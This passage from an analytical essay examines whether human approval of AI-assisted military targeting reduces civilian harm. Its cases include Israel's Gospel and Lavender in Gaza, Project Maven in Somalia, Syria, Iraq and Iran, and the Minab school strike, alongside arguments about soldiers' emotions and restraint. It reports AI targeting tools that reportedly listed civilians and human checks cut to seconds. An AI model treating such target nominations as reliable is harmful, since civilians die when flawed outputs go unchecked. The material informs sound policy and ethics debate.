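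As one remedy, Shereshevsky discusses tightening the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with their military advantage. The law could presume a software-assisted strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would limit lawful destruction directly, rather than as a side effect of slow staff work. But it might encourage the defending side to place more soldiers and weapons among civilians.

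### When approval costs lives

The opposing argument is that once machines identify targets better than people, requiring human approval will get people killed. Heller (2023) writes that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and feels no fear or anger. Real soldiers have biases, negative emotions and physical limits, and he thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers do.

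There is plenty of evidence that soldiers misidentify people. CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the American armed forces, attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Such errors show that human judgement is a weak standard to beat, but not that machines have beaten it. CNA's figure is a share of casualties and does not measure how often soldiers misidentify people, and nobody knows whether software would have identified the girls correctly.

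Even when a machine is very accurate, human approval can either increase or reduce deaths. A reviewer can only remove nominations, so approval can increase deaths only by letting targets go or delaying strikes. At 99 per cent precision, the careful reviewer prevents six wrong strikes and refuses 99 right ones. If one in ten of those missed targets later kills somebody, the refusals lead to about ten deaths. Approval then increases total deaths if each wrong strike would have killed one person, but reduces them if each would have killed two. At 90 per cent precision, the reviewer prevents 60 wrong strikes and the refusals lead to about nine deaths, so approval reduces total deaths in both cases.

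Delay can do harm even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. A truck that was alone on a road when the software found it may be in a market by the time an officer approves the strike.

The argument against mandatory approval is therefore strongest where precision is very high and a missed target is likely to kill people soon, as with a missile approaching a ship. It is weaker when the target is a person whose phone records resemble a fighter's. The commander also needs to know how precise the software is where the force is fighting, because the break-even ratio is eleven times as high at 99 per cent precision as at 90.

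Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer, argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force, even if it surpasses human targeting and could save many lives. But Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in harm could outweigh their objection, though they think the principle of restraint raises the standard that such weapons must meet. They also concede that programmers might one day build some restraint into the weapons.

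People can also prevent wrong strikes long before the final approval. CNA concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot will not eliminate the risk to civilians, and reports more success from reducing the number of decisions troops have to make in the heat of the moment. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan considered risks to civilians more carefully when planning operations, including by studying the normal pattern of life in an area. Wolf similarly argues that an army can reduce false nominations by decision-support systems by choosing target classes and identifying features more carefully.

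In the model, this work raises *p*. If it raised precision from 90 to 95 per cent, attacking all 1,000 nominations without review would result in 50 wrong strikes and 950 right ones, which is ten more wrong strikes but 140 more right ones than with careful review of the original list. Careful review of the improved list would result in 20 wrong strikes and 855 right ones, which is fewer wrong strikes and more right ones than with careful review of the original list.

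## What has human approval meant in Gaza, Somalia and Iran?

Armed forces have used targeting software in Gaza, Somalia and Iran, and as far as outsiders can tell, a person approved each strike. The checks that person could make varied widely. In Gaza, some Israeli officers reportedly confirmed only that the target was male. The US military has kept secret which of its strikes in Somalia involved the software. In Iran, an American missile hit a school that had stopped being part of a neighbouring naval base about ten years earlier. A longer review might have changed some of these targets, but it would have done little where the people approving them relied on the same faulty data as the software, or where the policy allowed the harm.

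### How Israel refilled its target bank

Israeli analysts used to compile their "target bank" for Gaza by hand. According to a Washington Post investigation, they had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts produced about 50 new targets a year this way, while their new machine produced 100 a day.

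The Israeli army's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) combines hundreds of predictive algorithms. It searches intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks, and suggests the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm looks for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed so heavily that the army's list of targets ran low, and the army used Gospel to add hundreds more so that the campaign could continue.

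Lavender is a similar system for identifying people to target. Fortune (2024), citing an investigation by the magazine +972, reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Its data included some civil defence workers, which may have raised the scores of other civilians with similar records.

Just Security puts the resulting pace at more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days and roughly 25,000 attacked in just over two months, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza. Israel had sometimes run out of targets in those wars.

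### Twenty seconds or five hours?

The best-known description of human approval in Gaza comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 in 2024. In the Longreads (2024) extract, one says that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was male. Early in the war, they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or check why Lavender had chosen someone. Fortune could not verify these accounts.

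The Israeli military rejects these accounts. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under its procedures, an analyst must examine the sources independently, a second intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must assess the expected civilian harm before deciding whether to strike. Neither Lavender nor Gospel may be the sole basis for choosing a target. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), the military also denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives.

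Part of this dispute is over how to describe Lavender. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that it also scores people by how likely they are to be militants, which goes beyond cross-referencing. The rest of the dispute may arise because the IDF describes what its officers must do, while the soldiers describe what some of them did.

The Post's investigation supports parts of both accounts. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was not the general rule. But at the start of the war, the army reduced the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at times officers had to confirm only that the target was male. One person familiar with the work thought that halving the checks was acceptable in a war,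 but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work."

Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels and rules of engagement that commanders had accepted. They are right that the commanders' rules matter, but they dismiss the early reports too readily. The Post's sources confirm that officers sometimes made only the check that +972 described. The two sets of times may also refer to different steps, since an analyst could spend an hour on the evidence before an officer approved the result in seconds. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports a 20-second review specifically for "time constrained" targets, and says that Israel routinely ran its systems at confidence levels as low as 80 per cent.

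The number of targets does not seem to explain the haste. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer who spent 20 seconds on each of "dozens" of targets a day. Sixty approvals at that speed take 20 minutes. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, the centre had more than five hours of staff time for each of the roughly 440 targets a day in the first month. This estimate is generous because many of the soldiers had other jobs and some nominations never became targets. Even so, the army probably had time for longer checks. According to Fortune's account, officers spent only seconds on checks because they considered most people on the list unimportant.

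### Which deaths could a careful officer have prevented?

Intelligence officers reportedly knew that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that means 90 per cent of the people it listed were militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 who were not. An officer who checked a target's sex could discover that a woman was using a militant's phone, but could not tell a male civil defence worker from a militant. An independent human source might have made that distinction, but the army had cut that check. More attention could have changed the outcome for people wrongly listed if the officer had time to look beyond Lavender's own data.

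The approving officer could not see some other errors. An internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language tools did not recognize important slang. For example, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from the literal meaning. Reports to senior commanders did not state whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so a commander who wanted to be more careful with the algorithm's findings would not have known which ones they were. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that there was no sign of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use, so a mistake that one analyst caught might reappear in the next list.

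The estimates of civilian harm had similar weaknesses. One soldier told the Post about a plan to bomb around 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many residents remained by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower. If the result was 25 per cent or less of the normal population, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. In a block where 40 people normally lived, green could mean that ten were still at home. The method also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. A commander could not have learned any of this from the green light, even with more time to look at it. Calling the residents would have been slower but would have given a better answer, and the soldier thought the military might once have done so.

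The largest part of the harm probably came from policy. At 1 pm on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). This New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Dawn reports that the military also removed a daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger. In 2014, by comparison, the military had accepted one civilian death for a high-level target, according to one of its former legal advisers. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed, and said it had consistently followed the law.

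Under such a rule, most civilian deaths can come from strikes on the right person. If an army made 100 strikes at 90 per cent precision and each killed five bystanders, well below the limit of 20, 510 civilians would die. Perfect identification would save only 60 of them, the ten people wrongly targeted and the 50 bystanders killed with them.

Permission to endanger 20 people mattered more because the software had listed so many low-ranking militants, and the list mattered more because the army was allowed to bomb their homes. One officer said he did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people, so low-ranking targets were also likely to be attacked with cheaper, less precise weapons.

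The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. But the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 per cent of the Palestinians whom Israeli forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. That makes it hard to describe the campaign as precise. The figure covers the whole campaign, including attacks with no connection to AI, so it cannot show whether the software made any given strike better or worse.

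American officials who examined the Israeli approach told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the law of war but was "leaning in towards autonomous processes" much further than the United States ever had (interview with Manson, GZERO Media, 2026). Manson's reporting on the American programme, however, shows that the United States had been using AI in its wars for years before most people knew about it.

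### What Project Maven does

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to develop software that recognises people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took a leading role. People now use the name Maven for a set of computer-vision algorithms that detect and track objects in video, satellite images and radar. They also use it for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts data from many sources on a single screen and helps staff move a target from detection to approval.

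An analyst can check an algorithm's label against the picture, but cannot do the same with a database entry or an informant's report that the Maven Smart System has added.

According to Manson's book on Maven, the US military introduced the programme in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, which may have made it an easier place to test unreliable software.

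### Did AI make strikes in Somalia deadlier?

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars records to compare the harm from American strikes in Somalia before and after the Maven software arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per 100 strikes in the table are calculated from the other figures.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
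|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

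Even this second part is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, so a rise from one in seven to one in five could easily be chance. A single strike that killed many people could also change the death rate considerably.

The rules for American strikes had also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that American forces had previously needed near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and now needed only reasonable certainty. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that they could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group Al Shabaab, whereas for most of the Obama years the person had to pose a threat to the United States. The administration also let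 lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

These changes could explain the whole increase even if AI had no effect. Strikes had already surged before December 2017. Amnesty counted 34 between Trump's declaration and the end of that year, more than in the previous five years together. The "before" period also includes about nine months under the looser rules, which complicates the comparison. Comparing those nine months with the nine that followed would be better, because the rules were more similar. But if one in seven strikes harmed civilians, the earlier period might contain only about five harmful strikes, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

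The US military disputes the casualty figures as well. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020, its Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade, both from one attack in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of strikes in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. A commander who believed the official count would have seen no reason to ask whether the software was making mistakes.

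The Airwars analysis therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of changes in the campaign. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published by The Intercept in partnership with Airwars, acknowledges that other factors contributed. Its more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence that the introduction of Maven reduced harm, is sound. Researchers would need to know which strikes used the software to go further, and that information remains classified. It is also not known how long officers in Somalia spent on each target, so it is impossible to judge whether more attention would have helped.

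### A van in Syria and a car in Iraq

A better-documented early strike took place in October 2019, during an American special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the two men had been driving him home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review.

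If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which is the kind of accuracy its developers measure, and a person decided that the vehicle was a threat. More accurate detection may not always protect civilians, since without Maven the people in that vehicle might have driven past unnoticed. A few more minutes of watching might have shown that the vehicle was leaving the area, but a commander in the middle of a raid had good reason to fear that waiting would endanger his troops.

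Airwars found another case in Iraq. In February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

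When Airwars asked whether AI had played a part in the strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Unless the military knows which strikes used AI, it cannot find out whether its software leads to more mistakes than its analysts do. The agency that runs much of Maven has since introduced a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label could help only if it stays attached to the target's file through approval and any later investigation.

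### A thousand targets in a day

Maven was already a standard part of American targeting when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Kahn and colleagues, Central Command used the Maven Smart System to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Airwars reported that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any other recent American or Israeli campaign.

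A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have spent longer on each, because many people can review targets at once and staff usually prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance. The official claims about Maven's capacity are more worrying. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the agency responsible for much of the programme, said that Maven could accept or reject 1,000 potential targets an hour. If the 20-person team that matched a targeting cell of 2,000 people had to review them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

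That comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq concerns an American unit's performance before the Iran war, and there is no equivalent figure for how many people reviewed targets in Iran. It also doesn't show what the other 1,980 people did. Some presumably moved data between computers, which software can do with no loss of judgement. Others may have known a particular town or noticed when two reports disagreed. A force that measures performance by the number of targets processed might not notice that it had lost those people's judgement.

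The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* cites reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths in the recent hostilities in Iran and argues that they cast doubt on the promise of precision. As in Gaza, such a total combines deaths from misidentified targets, deaths of bystanders near lawful targets, and deaths from strikes in which AI had no role.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest known mistake of the war came on its first day, when a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, including more than 100 children younger than 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty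 International's analysis of satellite images found that the school was inside the installation's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials give three causes: outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI. Each has a different implication for human approval.

If outdated intelligence was the main cause, the case resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where more time with the same records would not have helped. More human attention could still have saved the school if it had gone to checking the records against a newer source. Amnesty dated the wall from satellite images, so better information existed. An analyst who compared the record with a recent image could probably have seen that the building now stood outside the base, and might then have asked what it was.

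If the reports are right, the unheeded warnings are harder to excuse, because somebody had already noticed a problem. The reviewers only needed to receive the warning in time and have the authority to remove the target from the list. A slower approval process might have given such a warning more time to arrive, as it might have in Belgrade, but it would have made no difference if somebody with authority had read the warning and dismissed it.

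Over-reliance on AI is the least certain of the three. Staff may have assumed that someone had already checked a target on Maven's screen, when nobody had. They may just as well have trusted a list that people compiled years earlier and that Maven merely displayed. The second possibility is plausible because a Tomahawk usually attacks a fixed location. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The company could be right even if Maven presented the school as a target, because software that accurately displays an outdated record is working as intended. A better system might have compared the record with new images and warned the analyst that a wall had gone up.

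The Maven Smart System reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). In September, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

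By 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. To show what human approval meant in Minab, it would have to disclose when somebody last updated the building's record, who received the warnings, and whether Maven nominated the school as a target or the school was already on the list. If officers had approved the target long before the war and nobody looked at it again, the speed of the software on 28 February had little to do with the deaths. If Maven had nominated it that week, somebody had a few minutes or hours to ask for a recent photograph.

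## Would targeting be more humane without human emotions?

The wrongful strikes in Gaza, Somalia and Iran seem to have come mostly from bad data, weak checks and permissive rules. Other wrongful killings in war come from fear, anger or vengefulness, which weapons cannot feel. Some roboticists therefore expect machines to follow the law of war better than soldiers do. Critics reply that soldiers also feel pity, and sometimes spare people the law or their orders would let them kill.

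### A robot that can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons to think that autonomous robots could behave better in battle than people. Three are psychological. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger or panic. It also doesn't have to distort new information to fit an expected story, as the crew of the Vincennes apparently did. His other reasons are better sensors, faster use of information from many sources, and the chance that robots working beside soldiers would discourage crimes by recording them. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, acknowledges in a later essay that the US Army Research Office paid for part of his work.

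The argument about self-preservation is his best because it doesn't require the robot to be sophisticated. Suppose a car drives too fast towards a checkpoint. The driver may be a suicide bomber or a father hurrying to hospital. A soldier who waits to find out may die, but a robot can wait until the car stops or explodes, and if it explodes, the army loses only a machine. The captain of B-59 would have had less reason to call for his nuclear torpedo if he had been controlling an empty submarine remotely.

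This argument only works when the robot is the only thing in danger. A Patriot battery or a ship's gun protects people, and waiting to fire puts them at risk whether a person or a machine decides. A remote-controlled robot has the same advantage as an autonomous one, since its operator can also wait as the car approaches. The argument therefore supports keeping soldiers out of danger, but it gives no reason to let a machine make the decision.

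Anger is a better argument for autonomy, because a remote operator can still be angry. In the Israeli experiment on strike approval, the more vengeful participants approved more strikes. But people also make decisions in anger long before an attack, and a machine will carry out those decisions. Israel's military leaders loosened the limits on civilian harm on 7 October 2023, and software with no feelings would have applied the new limits whatever the leaders felt when they set them.

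Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes revenge after heavy losses, frustration, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot would not feel vengeful or frustrated, but it could still follow an unclear order, and its makers could program it to maximise the body count. Arkin also lists punishment and strategic advantage among the motives for killing civilians, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. However, a commander with those motives could still use a robot to act on them.

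### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a US Army mental health survey from Iraq. According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006. For the first time, it included questions about ethics. Some asked how often people had done certain things, and others how far they agreed with a statement. Arkin reports these answers, among others:

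| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| I would report a fellow soldier or Marine for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a unit member for unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| I faced ethical situations in which I did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

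Seventeen per cent of respondents agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. About 10 per cent said they had damaged Iraqi property, or hit or kicked a non-combatant, when it was not necessary.

These figures are uncertain, because *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives different ones for the same 1,320 soldiers. In its table, 44 per cent said they would report a killing, not 55, and 13 per cent had damaged property unnecessarily, which is more than the Army's figure for damage and violence combined. Neither account explains the difference. In both, though, around half the soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person. Some of them may have been undecided, since the scale had five points.

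The survey provides little evidence about targeting. Its published questions covered insults, broken property and kicks, but not whether soldiers had shot a civilian or mistaken one for a fighter. The survey team also chose the units that had seen the most combat, according to AP, so the results do not represent American troops in general.

Self-reports can show that misconduct happened, but they are a poor measure of how much. Even in an anonymous survey, some people will hide what they did, and each soldier had to judge whether a kick had been "necessary". The true figure for mistreatment is probably higher than 10 per cent. Answers about attitudes are even weaker evidence. The Mental Health Advisory Team (2008), which repeated the survey a year later, warned that nobody had validated the questions and that attitudes are only weakly linked to behaviour. Officials could also read the results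 too favourably. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reports that the Army's acting surgeon general said troops who had hostile thoughts had not acted on them by mistreating anyone, although one in ten had admitted mistreatment in the same survey.

The survey does support Arkin on anger. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants as those with low levels. But combat experience seems to matter most. Warner and colleagues found that once they took it into account, post-traumatic stress no longer predicted misconduct. The odds that a soldier had damaged property or hit someone unnecessarily roughly doubled with ten more points on their combat scale, which ran from 0 to 45. This is a rough estimate, because only 28 soldiers in that analysis admitted to either.

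Warner and colleagues also tested training as a remedy. In the winter of 2007–08, officers in one American brigade led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about scenes from war films such as *Platoon*. The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who would report a comrade for killing an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 per cent. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance.

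The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. But the second group had seen more combat, which should have made its behaviour worse. If an hour's discussion can change conduct this much, Arkin should compare his future robot with well-trained soldiers under good officers rather than with the soldiers of 2006.

### Did most soldiers refuse to shoot?

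Claims that people are naturally reluctant to kill often rest on the work of S.L.A. Marshall, an American journalist and Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in a given battle, and usually only about 15 per cent. He thought the average healthy man had an inner resistance to killing, often without realising it. If he was right, replacing soldiers with machines would remove a strong restraint on violence.

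Arkin cites the same figure, but treats it as a military failing, a lack of "offensive spirit". He says it came from interviews with 400 men, but Marshall claimed to have interviewed about 400 *companies*, and in lectures he raised the number to 603, according to American Heritage's *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn’t Shoot*.

There is little sign that Marshall collected the data. The historian Roger Spiller worked out that so many interviews would have kept him busy well after the war. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention", as HNN reports. The captain who travelled with Marshall in Europe could not remember him asking who had fired. In Korea in 1953, Lieutenant Frank Brennan escorted Marshall to interviews with small groups of men just back from combat. In *S. L. A. Marshall’s Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) reports that Brennan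 told him Marshall took a few cryptic notes and that firing came up only incidentally. Chambers thinks the famous figure was "probably a guess".

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Europe, thought the claim that only 15 per cent of soldiers would shoot was absurd. He asked how many six-man patrols an officer would have to send out to get one or two men willing to fire. At that rate, if patrols were chosen at random, more than a third of them would include nobody who would shoot.

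Canadian records also count against Marshall. According to Book and Sword's *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), the historian Robert Engen read 161 questionnaires that infantry officers had completed within weeks of leaving combat. None of the officers complained that their men fired too little, and several sources from the time record complaints that they fired too much. Marshall saw nervous troops fire at almost anything on Makin Island in 1943, but decided not to report it.

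Even if Marshall's figures had been accurate, they would not have proved that soldiers were reluctant to kill. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, points out that soldiers may hold fire because they are afraid, cannot see a target, or have orders not to give away their position. Marshall also rarely returned to the same company, so he could not know whether the same men held fire every time. Some soldiers certainly find it hard to kill, but Marshall's work gives no reason to think that most do, or that their reluctance would protect civilians.

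### Mercy and refusal

Better evidence of mercy comes from soldiers who described particular decisions. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man looked too much like a fellow human being. In the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath, disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, and handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

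Both enemy soldiers were lawful targets, so a machine that followed the law perfectly could have killed them. Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve restraint that goes beyond what the law requires, including acts of mercy like these. But Graves's scruple did not save the man in the bath. Mercy protects people unreliably because it depends on who holds the rifle and what they happen to see.

The law protects enemies who are surrendering or wounded, but they still depend on the same feelings. A person can understand a gesture of surrender that no programmer thought to include, but may shoot anyway. In 2011 a British Royal Marine, Sergeant Alexander Blackman, shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner and told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. An inquiry in Australia found credible evidence that 25 Australian military personnel had been involved in unlawfully killing 39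 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, who describe both cases, stress that the inquiry thought the vast majority of Australian special forces soldiers had behaved honourably. They argue that researchers have paid too little attention to why soldiers do things they know are wrong. A robot that recognised that the man was wounded and out of the fight would not have failed as Blackman did.

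Refusing unlawful orders is a different kind of restraint, because it can stop a crime that commanders want or tolerate. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 villagers. Some soldiers refused to take part. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He then reported the killings, and an officer ordered the troops to stop.

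Arkin could fairly reply that human soldiers carried out the massacre and that few of them resisted. He wants strict limits built into robots' software so that they would refuse every unlawful order. But the army that owns the robots also controls the software, and a government planning a massacre could remove the limits or never install them. A government that uses soldiers has to find enough people willing to kill, and keep the others from interfering or talking.

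In a 2015 post in The New Atlantis, a campaigner against autonomous weapons similarly argues that, in a nuclear crisis, a system that carried out doctrine exactly might remove the last restraint. The campaigner's examples include Petrov and the doubtful story of Arkhipov's veto.

A machine could therefore do better than soldiers in ordinary fighting and still make the worst crimes easier to commit. If robots cut wrongful killings in a war from 100 a year to 50, they would save 500 people over ten years. One extra massacre on the scale of My Lai, made possible because nobody was there to refuse, would cancel nearly all of that gain. The yearly figures are invented, and nobody knows how often refusals have prevented a massacre.

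### Distance and the drone crew

Technology can weaken restraint even when a person makes every decision. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies automation, described this effect in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004). An interface can act as a "moral buffer" by making an attack feel like office work, and a computer's recommendation can let the operator feel that the computer made the decision. One of her examples was missile-planning software in which a cheerful cartoon dog offered the user help.

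Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. About 65 per cent went up to the maximum when the victim was in another room, but only 30 per cent did when they had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate. Distance from the experimenter reduced obedience, and only about a fifth obeyed fully when the experimenter left and gave instructions by telephone. A drone operator is far from the target but may have a supervisor in the same room, and Milgram's results suggest that both conditions make people more likely to obey orders to cause harm.

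In *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (2017), Abraham Rutchick and colleagues asked people to put ladybirds into what they thought was a working grinder. The grinder did not work, and the insects survived. People who did the task through a video link put in more ladybirds than people in the same room. This also supports the idea of a buffer, but killing an insect is very different from killing a person, so the experiment does not show how large the buffer is in war.

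Arkin also worries about distance, writing that dropping bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq from a base in Nevada allows a kind of "numbed killing". He treats this as another reason to build limits into the weapons. Yet drone crews may see far more of their victims than bomber crews do. They can watch a man for days, see his children, and stay after a strike to count the bodies.

Studies of American drone crews have found that distance doesn't spare them distress. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber's *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2013) found that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 1,000 Air Force drone operators, and 4.3 per cent reported moderate to extreme symptoms of post-traumatic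 stress. That is less than the 10 to 18 per cent usually reported for troops returning from deployment.

These studies measured how crews felt but not whether they fired too readily. A crew member who was quick to strike may still suffer over it afterwards. Long hours and shift work also strain drone crews, so their distress does not reflect conscience alone.

One strike in Afghanistan shows that physical safety does not guarantee calm judgement. In February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles they believed were carrying fighters towards American troops. Analysts watching the same video in Florida reported seeing children, but the crew doubted the reports and played them down. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, which were full of civilians. The attack killed 15 or 16 people by the American count and 23 according to local Afghans. The Army's investigator called the crew's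 reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional".

The crew in Nevada were in no danger themselves, although they had reason to fear for the troops on the ground. They seem to have settled on a story and fitted the evidence to it, as the crew of the Vincennes had. This supports Arkin's claim that the problem lies in human judgement, not only in personal danger. It is equally strong evidence against the idea that a person at a screen will show compassion. However, the analysts who noticed the children were also at screens, and they were less involved in the crew's plan.

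If screens weaken restraint, autonomous weapons may weaken it further, because the person who launches one may never see whom it kills. Users might then launch these weapons more often or accept greater risks to civilians, even though distance would not make the weapon's own decisions less restrained.

### If machines made fewer mistakes

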